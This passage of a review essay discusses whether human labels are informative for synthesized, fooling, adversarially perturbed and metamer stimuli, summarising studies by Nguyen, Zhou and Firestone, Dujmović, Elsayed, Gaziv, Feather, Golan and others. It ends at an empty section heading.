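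The same paper proves that local queries often don't help. Without assumptions about how the data are distributed, even queries that change $n^{0.99}$ of an example's $n$ features give no real advantage in learning finite automata or general DNF formulas, because any algorithm that used them could be converted into one that uses none. For 1,000 features, $n^{0.99}$ is about 933, so such a query can differ from the original example in most of its features. Awasthi and colleagues have a related result for cases where no rule in the class fits the labels perfectly, which is usual with human labels. Their proof moves the examples so far apart that no query can be close to two of them, so queries that change a fixed number of features add nothing to what random examples provide.

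There is a trade-off between questions that people can understand and questions whose answers give a learning program the most information. Awasthi and colleagues note that most earlier query algorithms relied on questions very far from any real example.

Bary tested a method related to one-change queries on tweets. Labelers had classed each tweet as positive, negative or neutral and marked the words that expressed a feeling. She trained a simple classifier on only the marked words, which reduced the vocabulary from 3,182 words to 1,391. When it was trained on a tenth of the tweets, 77% of the tweets it classed as positive matched the labelers' answers. A classifier with the full vocabulary reached only 71%, even when trained on all the tweets. The labelers explained their answers only for real tweets, which is easier than judging invented ones.

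Invented text has also had some success. In *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-Supervised Sentence Classification*, Schumann and Rehbein (2019) had a program generate sentences for people to label. The resulting classifiers were competitive with those trained on carefully selected real sentences, and labeling took substantially less time. Schumann and Rehbein note that annotators have found generated images hard to interpret, even those made with newer image generators.

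### Choosing questions from real data

A program can avoid invented examples by looking through real ones and asking only about those that seem useful. In *query by committee*, the program reads a stream of unlabelled inputs and, for each one, randomly picks two rules that agree with every label so far. It asks for the input's label only if the two rules classify it differently. Freund, Seung and colleagues prove in *Information, prediction, and query by committee* that for a broad class of problems the error rate falls exponentially with the number of questions.

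They also show that invented questions have a weakness even when the oracle is perfect. Suppose the program has to find an unknown number between 0 and 1, and can ask whether any number it chooses is above or below the unknown one. If it always asks about the middle of the remaining range, each answer provides one bit and halves the error. Suppose instead that there are two unknown numbers, and future inputs will concern both equally. A program that spends every question on the first number still gains one bit each time, but its overall error never drops below the part that comes from the second. The committee avoids this because its questions come from the same source as the future inputs. It gains slightly less per question, about 0.84 bits, but its error keeps falling.

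Real handwriting also has the advantage that somebody wrote each character and usually meant a particular digit, so fewer questions are meaningless. But the program needs a lot of unlabelled data, because the two rules disagree less often as they improve. It asks about the characters they disagree on, and those may well be the most badly written ones. Freund and colleagues assume that every label is correct, and they list this among their main unrealistic assumptions. In their algorithm, one wrong label permanently eliminates the correct rule.

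### Ambiguous digits that people can read

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, also used invented digits, but to learn about the people. They trained a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each step they pushed the image towards a classifier's boundary. They wanted some images to make one classifier give equal probability to two digits, such as 3 and 7, and others to make one classifier confident of a 3 and another confident of a 7. The diffusion model kept the results looking like handwriting. Without it, the images were unrecognisable and people's answers were close to random, as one might expect from Lang and Baum's experience.

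In a separate experiment, they showed people an earlier set of 20,000 generated images and asked only whether each one was a digit. A model trained on these answers helped steer generation and filter out images that people would probably reject. This mattered because people in the main task had to choose a digit from 0 to 9, even if an image didn't look like one.

In the main task, 400 participants each answered 500 questions. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 of them, more than a third, for scoring below 70% on a few check questions. The resulting dataset, variMNIST, contains 116,715 answers from the remaining 246 participants on 19,943 images.

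Wei and colleagues sorted the images by how people responded to the two intended digits:

- An image was a *success* if at least 80% of the answers were one of the two digits and each digit received at least 10%.
- It was a *bias* if the two digits received at least 80% between them but one of them received less than 10%.
- It was a *failure* if the two digits together received less than 80%.

On average, nearly 80% of images were either a success or a bias. So people usually saw at least one of the intended digits, but they didn't necessarily disagree about which. The results also depended heavily on the pair of digits. More than 35% of the images for 1 and 7 were successes, but fewer than 3% for 7 and 8.

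The rule for success is quite lenient. Each image received only about six answers, so an image would count as a success if five people chose 3 and one chose 7, even if that one person had pressed the wrong key. Two other findings are stronger evidence that the ambiguity was real. People took longer over images that divided them, and their disagreements were predictable.

To test this, Wei and colleagues took classifiers trained on ordinary digits and trained them further on the participants' answers. The classifiers then matched people's answers about 20 percentage points more often on images held back from training. Training on a single participant's answers added about 5 more points for that participant, and improved the match for 241 of the 246 participants. One classifier also became much better at predicting which images people would disagree about. The rank correlation between its uncertainty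 and people's uncertainty rose from 0.08 to 0.74.

These labels can't be checked against a true digit, but they are good evidence about the people who gave them. People who would give Lang and Baum's program inconsistent answers can still be quite consistent with themselves.

The gain from individual training doesn't prove that people saw different digits, because somebody who presses 9 whenever she is unsure would also become easier to predict. In a laboratory study with 18 participants, Wei and colleagues trained a model of each person and generated images meant to make one member of a pair answer, say, 3 and the other 7. Pairs disagreed only about 3 percentage points more often on these images than on the original ones, but the share of disagreements that went in the intended direction rose by about 12 points. The effect is modest, but the models had learned something about how particular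 people differ.

The same group obtained similar results with faces. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated faces with expressions between two emotions, such as anger and fear, and showed each one for a fifth of a second. Participants chose from six emotions. After excluding 34 of 100 people, Deng and colleagues had 22,450 answers on 1,678 images, or about 13 per image. They set a stricter rule for success, which required each intended emotion to receive more than 25% of the answers, although the two together needed only 60%. Again, nearly 80% of the images were a success or a bias. Training on the participants' pooled answers improved predictions by 5% to 35%, depending on the classifier, and training on individuals' answers added 1% to 3.5%.

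## Can people tell what a machine sees in a nonsense image?

Zhou and Firestone's participants matched the classifier's answers on fooling images more often than chance, although people's answers were close to random for the digits that Wei and colleagues generated without a diffusion model. Later researchers have disputed how much people can tell about what a classifier sees in fooling images, and how they do it.

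### How to evolve a fooling image

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, bred images by random mutation and selection. They mainly used AlexNet, a neural network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Their program kept the highest-scoring image so far in each category. At each step, it picked one of these images, altered it at random and ran the result through AlexNet. The altered image replaced the stored one in any category where it scored higher, so an image that scored poorly as a bagel could still be kept as the best pinwheel so far.

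They stored the images in two ways. In the *direct encoding*, every pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and mutate separately, so the images look like television static. In the *indirect encoding*, a formula computes each pixel's colour from its position, and mutations alter the formula. One mutation can change the whole picture, which produces symmetry and repeated shapes.

The indirect encoding worked better. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in the champions was 88%, about the same as for natural photographs. Its median confidence in the static images was only 22% after 20,000 generations, although the images for 45 of the categories reached 99%. A network that classified handwritten digits was much easier to fool. Both encodings soon produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the network labeled with 99.99% confidence.

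Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that the images would be recognisable. Their main explanation for why they weren't is that a classifier only has to tell categories apart, so an image needs only the features that distinguish its category. The starfish image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water but does not show a starfish. The network estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of category $y$ given image $x$, but not $p(x)$, how likely such an image is to occur. An estimate of $p(x)$ could have helped identify the image as unlike any photograph.

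They described some of the images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but also noticed that people who know an image's label can often see the reason for it. A few images, including a chain-link fence and a strawberry, resemble their categories. In any experiment that shows people a list of labels, the list itself may therefore help them find something in the image.

### Guessing the machine's answer

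Zhou and Firestone used 48 of the indirectly encoded images and eight images of static. In most tasks, people guessed the machine's answer. About 200 people did each task online, and the researchers excluded those who clicked through too fast from the analysis. The table gives the results for fooling images. A participant or an image counts as "above chance" if there were more matches than guessing would produce on average.

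| Task | Average agreement | Chance level | Participants above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 74% | 50% | 98% | 94% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 62% | 50% | 91% | 71% |
| Guess the machine's label from 48 | 10% | 2% | 88% | 79% |
| "What is this?", same 48 labels | 10% | 2% | 90% | 81% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 29% | 12.5% | 81% | 100% |

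In the first task, the wrong label came from another of the 48 images. Zhou and Firestone worried that this was too easy, since someone could choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for the golden blob just because bagels are golden. So in the second task, the wrong answer was AlexNet's second-ranked label, which for the blob was "pretzel". People still favoured the top-ranked label, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features" of the images.

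With all 48 labels on the screen, the machine's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

For the static images, participants saw a label such as "robin" with five photographs of robins, and chose the static image that matched it best. They improved as the task went on. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people were getting used to the images, but *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019) points out that all eight images stayed in view, so people could rule out the ones they had already used. Elimination alone would not raise agreement above chance, because someone who matches eight labels to eight images at random, using each image once, gets one right on average, the same as with independent guesses. But elimination would let a person who recognises two of the images do better on the other six.

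### What "90% of participants" means

In the tasks with 48 labels, participants matched the machine on fewer than five of the 48 images on average, and none of the 335 people in those two tasks matched it on as many as half. The finding that about 90% of participants agreed with the machine therefore does not mean that people usually gave the machine's answer. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers calculated most of the averages in the table when they reanalysed the data for *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

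The percentage is high because the standard for counting someone is low. A guesser expects one match in 48 trials. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who had at least two matches, and half of those who had exactly one. A blindfolded participant has a 26% chance of two or more matches and a 37% chance of exactly one, so a blindfolded group would score

$$P(\text{two or more}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{exactly one}) \approx 0.26 + 0.19 = 0.45.$$

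There is also a stricter way to count, which includes only participants whose own results are statistically significant. Here are all three measures for the task of guessing from 48 labels:

| Measure | Result | Result from pure guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with more matches than expected | 88% | about 45% |
| Participants significantly above chance | 47% | about 2% |
| Average share of images matched | 10% | 2% |

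The 47% comes from *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, which presents the lower figures as corrections. But 88% and 47% measure different things and have different baselines, so the difference between them doesn't mean that the effect has shrunk. The strict count also depends heavily on the number of trials. In the static task, participants had only eight trials each and had to match the machine on at least five to pass, which only 8% did.

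Firestone reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal published his review with their replies. He compares the original measure to a test of a diet that somebody has called totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet does something, even if most of them lose very little. An average might not show how many people lost weight, since a few could have lost a lot while most gained. He and Zhou wanted to refute the claim that the images were totally unrecognisable, and for that it's enough that nearly everyone does slightly better than guessing. He adds that a baseline of 45% makes 88% more impressive than a baseline of 50% would. He also says that participants often answered within seconds, too fast to have read 48 labels, so low agreement in that task is unsurprising. According to Firestone, Nguyen later agreed that "totally unrecognizable" might have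 been an overstatement.

Dujmović and colleagues reply that Nguyen's paper said only that such images are possible. They add that Zhou and Firestone had also written of "surprisingly universal agreement" with the machine.

Firestone's measure shows that people find something in many of these images. But the average matters more to someone who wants to use the labels, and a participant choosing from 48 labels failed to match the machine nine times in ten. Asking more people helps less than this average might suggest. Suppose each of the 161 participants in the guessing task had a 10% chance of picking the machine's label for any image, and spread their other answers evenly over the remaining 47 labels. The machine's label would get about 16 votes and each of the others about three, so it would almost always win. In fact, it was the most popular answer for only a quarter of the images.

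Agreement varied greatly from image to image. A few images, such as the chain-link fence, look like the thing in the label, and it's doubtful whether they should count as fooling images. Others have some feature of the category, like the repeating rectangles in the image AlexNet labeled a computer keyboard. Dujmović and colleagues report that agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images. Firestone objects that agreement was numerically above chance on 39 of the 48, so the 21 probably include images where it was slightly but not significantly above chance. Even by his count, people did no better than guessing on nine images.

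### How the other labels affect agreement

Agreement also depends on which wrong answers the experimenter offers. Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the 48 images, with four labels for each. One group chose between the machine's label and three random labels from the original list, and agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time, about twice the chance level of 25%. For the other group, the researchers picked wrong labels that shared a visible feature with the image. For example, AlexNet labeled an image containing a fluorescent orange curve a volcano, so this group chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can have a glowing orange part. This group agreed with the machine only 28.5% of the time, which is slightly but significantly above chance.

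Elimination would explain both results. A person who sees only an orange curve, and no volcano, can still rule out any label for an object with no orange in it. If that removes two of the three random labels, she guesses between the remaining two and matches the machine half the time. If all four labels fit an orange curve, she sees the same thing but can't rule any out, so she matches the machine a quarter of the time.

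Zhou and Firestone's second task was meant to rule out this kind of explanation, but may not have. AlexNet was more than 99% confident in its first choice for most of these images, leaving less than 1% for all the other categories combined. Its second choice may therefore have had little to do with the image, and isn't necessarily the label people would find hardest to reject.

Firestone calls Dujmović and colleagues' choice of similar-looking labels close to "double-dipping", because they picked labels that looked right to their own human eyes and then found that other people agreed. Dujmović and colleagues accept that their experiment doesn't show what people would do with all 1,000 labels. They limited the problem by avoiding labels close in meaning to the machine's, so "acoustic guitar" was never an alternative to "electric guitar". Firestone's objection is a good reason not to treat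 28.5% as people's true level of agreement, but it also applies to 49.8%, because both numbers depend on which other labels were on the list. AlexNet, by contrast, gave its answer with more than 99% confidence when all 1,000 categories were available.

### Other images of the same kind

Whether people agree with a network's label for an evolved image depends on which image they see. The choice of image would matter little if people and networks had a similar idea of what, say, a penguin looks like. Nguyen's group had evolved five images for each category, all of which the network classified confidently. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people to pick the most and least typical image in each of ten categories, then had new participants choose between the network's label and random wrong ones. Agreement with the network was well above chance for the most typical images and significantly below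 chance for the least typical. People who were guessing would have been at chance, so the least typical images must have looked more like the wrong labels. In an earlier version of this experiment, replacing one "tile roof" with another reduced agreement from 75% to about 17%.

Firestone answers that he and Zhou had predicted the method would produce some images that people can decipher and some that they can't. They had also used the images that Nguyen's group chose to publish instead of looking for difficult ones, which makes their sample fairer than a deliberately biased one. But a published selection isn't a random sample of what the method produces, so it can't show how often people would succeed on a new fooling image.

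Another experiment compared images evolved to fool AlexNet with images evolved to fool the digit classifier, with ten possible answers for each, so chance was 10%. People agreed with AlexNet about 26% of the time. They agreed with the digit classifier 13.5% of the time on images made with the indirect encoding and 10.4% on static. Part of the small excess over chance on the digit images seems to come from people's habit of answering "0" or "1" more often than the other digits. When Dujmović and colleagues allowed for this, average agreement on 16 of the 20 digit images was 10.2%. In an earlier paper by the same group, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (2019), people also rated their confidence, and their ratings were far below the networks' 99.6%.

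People failed most clearly on new static images made by Dujmović and colleagues. The researchers started from random pixels and adjusted each image step by step to raise a network's confidence in a chosen category, until it passed 99%. Participants saw three of these images with five photographs of one category, and picked the image that belonged to that category. They performed at chance for both networks tested, and did not match any single image to its category significantly more often than chance. These images seem to have lacked the small central "object" that Zhou and Firestone had noticed in their eight static images.

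Firestone accepts the result but suggests that the patterns may be too fine for human eyes. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether people and networks have similar concepts. The authors doubt that eyesight explains the disagreement in general, because networks also make mistakes when someone changes an object's colour or turns it to an unusual angle, and people can easily see those changes. The reason doesn't matter for labeling, because the information is lost before the label is given in either case.

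Low agreement between people and a network would mean little if networks also disagreed with each other, and they often do. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to only 21% of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved for GoogLeNet. Dujmović and colleagues therefore selected 20 images to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. They also asked 20 people to suggest labels for each image. People's agreement with the networks was again well above chance when the wrong answers were random labels, but it fell below chance when the wrong answers were based on these suggestions.

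### What an insensitive test can miss

Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argue that experiments can also make people seem to perceive less than they do. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can't say what is in front of them but can answer correctly when asked whether a line is horizontal or vertical. A forced choice can bring out partial knowledge that someone might leave out of a free description because it is vague or uncertain.

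They tested this with sound. Earlier researchers had taken voice commands and removed the parts of the sound that a speech-recognition program didn't use. The program could still transcribe the clips, but people heard noise, and when the researchers asked them to write down the words, nobody could. Lepori and Firestone made clips in the same way and asked easier questions, with 100 people in each experiment:

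- Participants heard a clip played forwards and backwards and chose which version was speech. They were right 70.6% of the time. When they heard one clip at a time, it was 62.2%.
- Participants heard a familiar phrase without its last word, such as "It is no use crying over spilled", and chose between two endings. They were right 67.6% of the time. In a repeat of the experiment, they saw the endings only after the clip had finished, and were right on 69.8% of the trials where they had played it just once.
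- Participants heard a sum such as "six minus two" and chose between two answers. They were right 64.6% of the time.

Chance was 50% throughout. The sums are the strongest evidence, because one misheard number usually makes the answer impossible to work out. But a person who caught only "minus" could guess that the smaller answer was more likely, so Lepori and Firestone looked separately at trials where that guess would be wrong. People were right on 67.8% of them.

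The scores are still modest. If a listener either fully understood the sum in a clip or guessed, a score of 64.6% would mean that she understood about 29% of the clips. That is much better than the 0% the transcription test suggested, but she would be guessing on most clips, and her answers wouldn't show which ones.

These results are a good reason not to conclude that an input is meaningless to people just because they can't describe it. But unlike fooling images, the clips began as sentences, so "four" is the correct answer to "six minus two" whatever a program transcribed. The golden blob didn't begin as a picture of a bagel, so it may contain no trace of one for a sensitive test to recover.

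Lepori and Firestone also note that a sensitive test can reveal differences. If people consistently preferred another label for the image that AlexNet labeled a baseball, this would be strong evidence that they and the network represent it differently. The experiments in which agreement fell below chance come close to showing this.

### Agreement with a machine is not accuracy

In the experiments with similar-looking wrong labels, Dujmović and colleagues also measured how often two randomly chosen people gave the same answer. People agreed with each other more than with the networks, even on the images that nearly all the networks labeled alike. So people's answers carry some information, much of it probably about how the images look to people.

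Some of this agreement may have nothing to do with the images, however. In another of Zhou and Firestone's tasks, participants saw a slightly altered digit and guessed which wrong digit a machine had taken it for. According to *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, people answered "8" very often, whatever the machine's answer was. People who press 8 when they have no idea will agree with each other, which could make their answers look more consistent than their perceptions were. If the machine's answers were spread evenly over the digits, this habit would match them only at the chance rate of 11%, so it can't explain why average agreement with the machine in that task was 16%.

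Neither kind of agreement shows that a label is true. Someone who says that the golden blob shows a bagel has made the same mistake as the machine. Training a new classifier on such labels would teach it the errors that the fooling images exposed. Perhaps only a few of the 48 images, such as the chain-link fence, have an accurate label on the list. For the others, the accurate answer would be "none of these", but participants could not give that answer.

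Nguyen and colleagues trained new networks with an extra category for fooling images, which they filled with thousands of their evolved images. They then evolved new images to fool those networks. With ImageNet, median confidence in the new fooling images fell from 88% to 12%. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the extra category, so it had partly learned to detect the drawing method. With digits, the extra category didn't help. After 15 rounds of retraining, evolution still found unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

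## How do people respond to distorted and model-generated stimuli?

Unlike most fooling images, perturbed images still show something that people can name. Researchers generally assumed that the perturbation, which looks like faint noise, had no effect on human answers. Experiments since 2018 have shown that it can have a small effect or a very large one, depending on how researchers make the perturbation and what they ask people.

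### Photographs shown for a sixteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made the task hard enough for a weak effect to show. Their 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast noise, and then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The researchers optimised each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, which makes it more likely to fool a network it was not optimised against. They also put a filter in front of each network that blurred the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The perturbation could change each colour value by up to 32 of 255 levels. People could see the perturbation, but with unlimited time they would generally still have named the original animal.

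Any noise makes a photograph harder to read, so the researchers controlled for this by turning each perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped version contains the same amount and texture of noise, but it no longer lines up with the photograph. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright version succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the upright version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which includes the same data, reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points.

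In another test, participants had to choose between two categories when neither was correct. For example, a participant sorting cats from dogs might see an airplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog". Participants chose the targeted category more than half the time for all three pairs of categories. Poor image quality can't explain this, because blurring an airplane doesn't make it look more like a dog than a cat. The bias was significant only when people answered quickly.

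Elsayed and colleagues ask whether their altered photographs fooled people or changed the correct label. They assume that an altered photograph keeps its original label, because people with no time limit still give it that label. They therefore use the labels people give without a time limit to decide that the labels people give quickly are wrong, which works only when the two differ. They point out that anyone who wants to fool people with unlimited time will need a better source of truth than human labels.

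### Which of two omelettes looks more like a cat?

When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit, people telling cats from dogs still made slightly more mistakes with upright perturbations than with flipped ones (13.5% against 8.9%). But an upright perturbation may simply cover the parts of the animal that people need to see, so the researchers instead showed participants two nearly identical versions of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, say, a cat.

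Asking people to choose between two differently perturbed copies of an image can reveal effects too small to change how they name a single image. When people name a photograph of an omelette, their answer depends on the omelette, and participants who classified single images made few errors even with the largest perturbations in these experiments. In the paired task, both images show the same omelette, so any consistent preference must come from the perturbations.

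The researchers ran three versions of the task:

- In the first, 389 people saw two versions of, for example, a cat photograph, one perturbed to look more like a cat to the networks and the other less. This is a natural question, but a perturbation could make a cat more cat-like just by sharpening the picture.
- In the second, 396 people saw a photograph of something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. The amount of noise was equal, but people might have chosen whichever image looked more distorted. A further control experiment suggested that they did not.
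- In the third, 389 people saw one version perturbed towards "cat" and another towards "truck". The researchers asked in some blocks which was more cat-like and in others which was more truck-like. Someone who always picked the sharper or more distorted image would give the same answer to both questions, but participants' answers changed with the question.

On average, people chose the image that the networks favoured about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first version, and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation but was detectable even when no colour value changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. At that size, participants in the third version chose the expected image 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the perturbations.

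An answer that is right 52% of the time carries about 0.001 bits of information about which image the perturbation favours, compared with 0.40 bits for the network's answer. If everyone had the same independent 52% chance of being right on a pair of images, a majority vote would need about 1,700 people to be right 95% of the time. The experiment could detect such a weak signal because 389 participants each answered 96 questions, for a total of more than 37,000 answers. But these answers only establish an average over many images. On a particular pair, people may lean the other way, and asking more of them would then make the majority more likely to be wrong.

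The participants' answers are evidence that human vision responds to some of the same faint patterns as the networks, but they aren't information about cats. Both images showed omelettes, so the accurate answer to "which is more cat-like?" might well have been "neither", but participants couldn't choose it. They also knew that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's, although the instructions told them to use their own perceptual judgment.

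### Perturbations that change what people see

A different kind of network produces much stronger effects. In *adversarial training*, a program repeatedly computes a perturbation that would fool the network, then trains the network to keep its original answer. The resulting network, called *robust*, can still be fooled, but the perturbations that fool it look more meaningful to people.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared perturbations from robust and standard networks. Online, 119 people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The researchers measured the size of a perturbation $\delta$ by

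$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to one colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. They focused on perturbations of size 30 or less. Two typical photographs from ImageNet are about 130 apart on this measure. Since each image has 150,528 colour values, a size of 30 is equivalent to changing every value by about 20 of 255 levels.

Perturbations from the standard network hardly affected people's answers. With perturbations of size 30 from a robust network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular new category, people chose it about 60% of the time, versus 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph from the new category, within the same size limit, had no such effect. The size of a perturbation is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on human labels.

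The disruption doesn't seem to come from the brief display, because it was much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. The starting image didn't matter much either. People chose the intended category 55% of the time when the starting images were arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time when they were random noise, although Gaziv and colleagues say that the results from noise were often unconvincing for some categories. The researchers could also target two categories at once, such as frog and bird, and often produce an image in which people could recognise features of both.

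Gaziv and colleagues' finding about standard networks doesn't contradict the omelette experiments. They asked people to name single images, and a bias of a few percentage points in choosing between two images that don't show cats would be hard to detect that way.

Counting 90% of these answers as errors assumes that the original label is the right standard, which is doubtful here. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) point out in *Controversial stimuli* that when a perturbation is large, people and the network may agree on what the new image contains, which makes it a valid example of the new category. Suppose a program alters a photograph of a dog until most people call it a bird. The camera photographed a dog, but "bird" may be the right label for what the image now looks like. Anyone training a classifier on the altered image has to choose between these labels. Adversarial training keeps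 the original label, which is safer when perturbations are small, and those used to train Gaziv and colleagues' most effective network had a size of only 3.

The 60% figure is also an average over images and people. It could come from images that each change the responses of about six people in ten, or from a mixture of images that change nearly everyone's responses and images that change almost nobody's. Gaziv and colleagues leave open which of these changes are common to everyone and which are specific to individuals.

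### Stimuli that a network treats as equal

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same, because the eye has only three types of colour sensor and both lights excite each type equally. Vision scientists call such stimuli *metamers*. A *model metamer* is a stimulus that differs from a natural image or sound but produces almost the same activity at some stage of a neural network.

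Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people recognise these stimuli. To make one, they ran a photograph through a network and recorded the activity $A$ at one stage. They then started from random noise, which produced some other activity $A'$, and adjusted the noise step by step to reduce

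$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}.$$

In these networks, each stage receives its input from the one before, so activity that matches at one stage also matches at every later stage. The network therefore gives the noise the same label as the photograph. Early stages keep most of the detail in an image, so their metamers closely resemble the photograph. Late stages discard more, so very different images can produce the same activity. If the network discards only what people also ignore when they recognise objects, people should still recognise the metamer.

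In the image experiments, participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. In the sound experiments, participants heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possible words. The image experiments had 270 participants in total and the sound experiments had 120, with about 20 in each experiment.

People recognised metamers from early network stages well, but did worse with each later stage. At the last stages of standard image networks, people were close to chance, while the networks still confidently assigned the metamers to the intended class. Many of the images looked like static, and the late-stage sounds were like noise. The same happened with networks trained on much larger datasets, without category labels, or to rely less on texture.

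Feather and colleagues also checked whether people made the same mistakes. They randomly split the participants into two halves, counted how often each half confused one category with another, and compared the two patterns. For late-stage metamers, they found no reliable similarity. If people had seen the metamers of dogs as bears, for instance, both halves would have shown it. The comparison would probably miss a general habit of clicking on one category, because the researchers used shuffled answers as the baseline, and shuffling doesn't change how often people choose each category. Apart from such habits, the answers seem to have been guesses.

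This experiment counted an answer as correct if it matched the photograph or speech used to make the metamer. But the metamer began as noise, so the only information it contains about a dog in the photograph is what the network retained. By the last stage, this was enough for the network but almost useless to people. In the earlier chain from concept to label, the information was lost between the input and the labeler's perception, so more careful labelers would not recover it.

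Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, while training with random perturbations of equal size did not. This fits Gaziv and colleagues' results. But metamers from the late stages of even the best networks were still harder to recognise than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a network resisted perturbations and how easily people recognised its metamers.

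### Letting people guide the search

Metamers made this way show what a network ignores, and people are tested only at the end. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) uses people's answers to find human metamers more directly. Its program starts from a photograph and changes it in a direction suggested by a robust network, such as a shift in one kind of texture. A participant sees the original and the altered image one after the other, in random order. The participant then sees a copy of one of them and says which one it matches.

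After two correct answers in a row, the program makes the change smaller. After one mistake, it makes the change larger. If her chance of a correct answer is $p$, two correct answers in a row have probability $p^2$, so the size of the change settles where

$$p^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad p \approx 0.707.$$

If a participant guesses whenever she doesn't notice the difference, a score of 70.7% means that she notices it about 41% of the time. The program generates new images during the session. Each of the eight participants completed 1,350 trials over two days.

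Participants were less sensitive to changes based on the network's earliest stage than to changes based on its middle and late stages. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision less well at the early stage, where it responds to differences that people overlook. Feather and colleagues found the worst mismatch at late stages, but they measured the opposite failure, in which the network does not respond to differences that matter to people. Kamao and colleagues also used images close to real photographs, where a network may behave more like a person than it does on images that began as noise. They tested only eight people, one network and a small set of directions, so their result may not hold more generally.

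The matching task has an advantage over naming because it has a correct answer even if nobody can say what the images show. The third image is a copy of one of the first two. Researchers can therefore measure how much people perceive in an uninterpretable input without asking them to categorize it. But a correct match shows only that the person noticed a difference between the images, and they may still not know whether an image shows a dog.

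### Images on which two models disagree

When researchers perturb a photograph, they have to assume that they know its correct label. Golan and colleagues avoid this by making images on which two models disagree, which they call *controversial stimuli*. If model $A$ classifies an image as a 7 and not a 3, and model $B$ classifies it as a 3 and not a 7, at least one of them must be wrong. To find such an image $x$, they start from noise and adjust the pixels to raise the score

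$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7 \mid x),\; 1 - p_A(3 \mid x),\; p_B(3 \mid x),\; 1 - p_B(7 \mid x)\,\}.$$

For example, if $A$ gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 3 a probability of 0.1, while $B$ gives 3 a probability of 0.8 and 7 a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.7. The score is high only if both models are confident and disagree. These images need not resemble handwriting, unlike the boundary digits that Wei and colleagues generated.

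In the first experiment, 30 people rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. For each image, they rated how likely it was that each of the ten digits was present, from 0% to 100%. They could rate several digits highly or rate all ten at zero, so nobody had to choose a digit when they saw none. In the second experiment, 60 people in two groups did the same for categories such as cat and horse. Each group saw 60 ordinary images and 420 controversial ones, which were designed to make classifiers of small colour photographs disagree.

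People's responses depended on which two models the researchers had set against each other. When both were ordinary digit classifiers, the images were mostly meaningless to people, whose answers agreed with neither model. Some of the models learn what digits look like as well as how to tell them apart. When the pair included one of these, people almost always recognised the image as the digit that this model detected. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' explanation that fooling images arise because a classifier doesn't estimate how likely an image is to occur.

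Golan and colleagues predicted each participant's ratings from the average ratings of the others, and these predictions were better than those of all nine digit models and all seven photograph models. This is good evidence that people respond to strange images in partly shared ways, but it doesn't mean that they saw the same objects. The comparison included ordinary images, on which people mostly agree, and two people who give an image zero on all ten ratings also count as agreeing.

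In the second experiment, new instructions easily removed those zeros. In pilot runs, a minority of participants had given zero to every category whenever an image wasn't natural. Golan and colleagues considered this too conservative, so they told participants that each image contained hints of at least one category, asked them to give at least 25% to anything an image reminded them of, and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise. These instructions make sense if the aim is to compare models with people's faintest impressions. But Golan and colleagues also write that the images from some pairs of models do not appear to humans to contain any of the categories. The participants who answered zero may have been the most accurate about what was in those images.

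### What decides whether people agree

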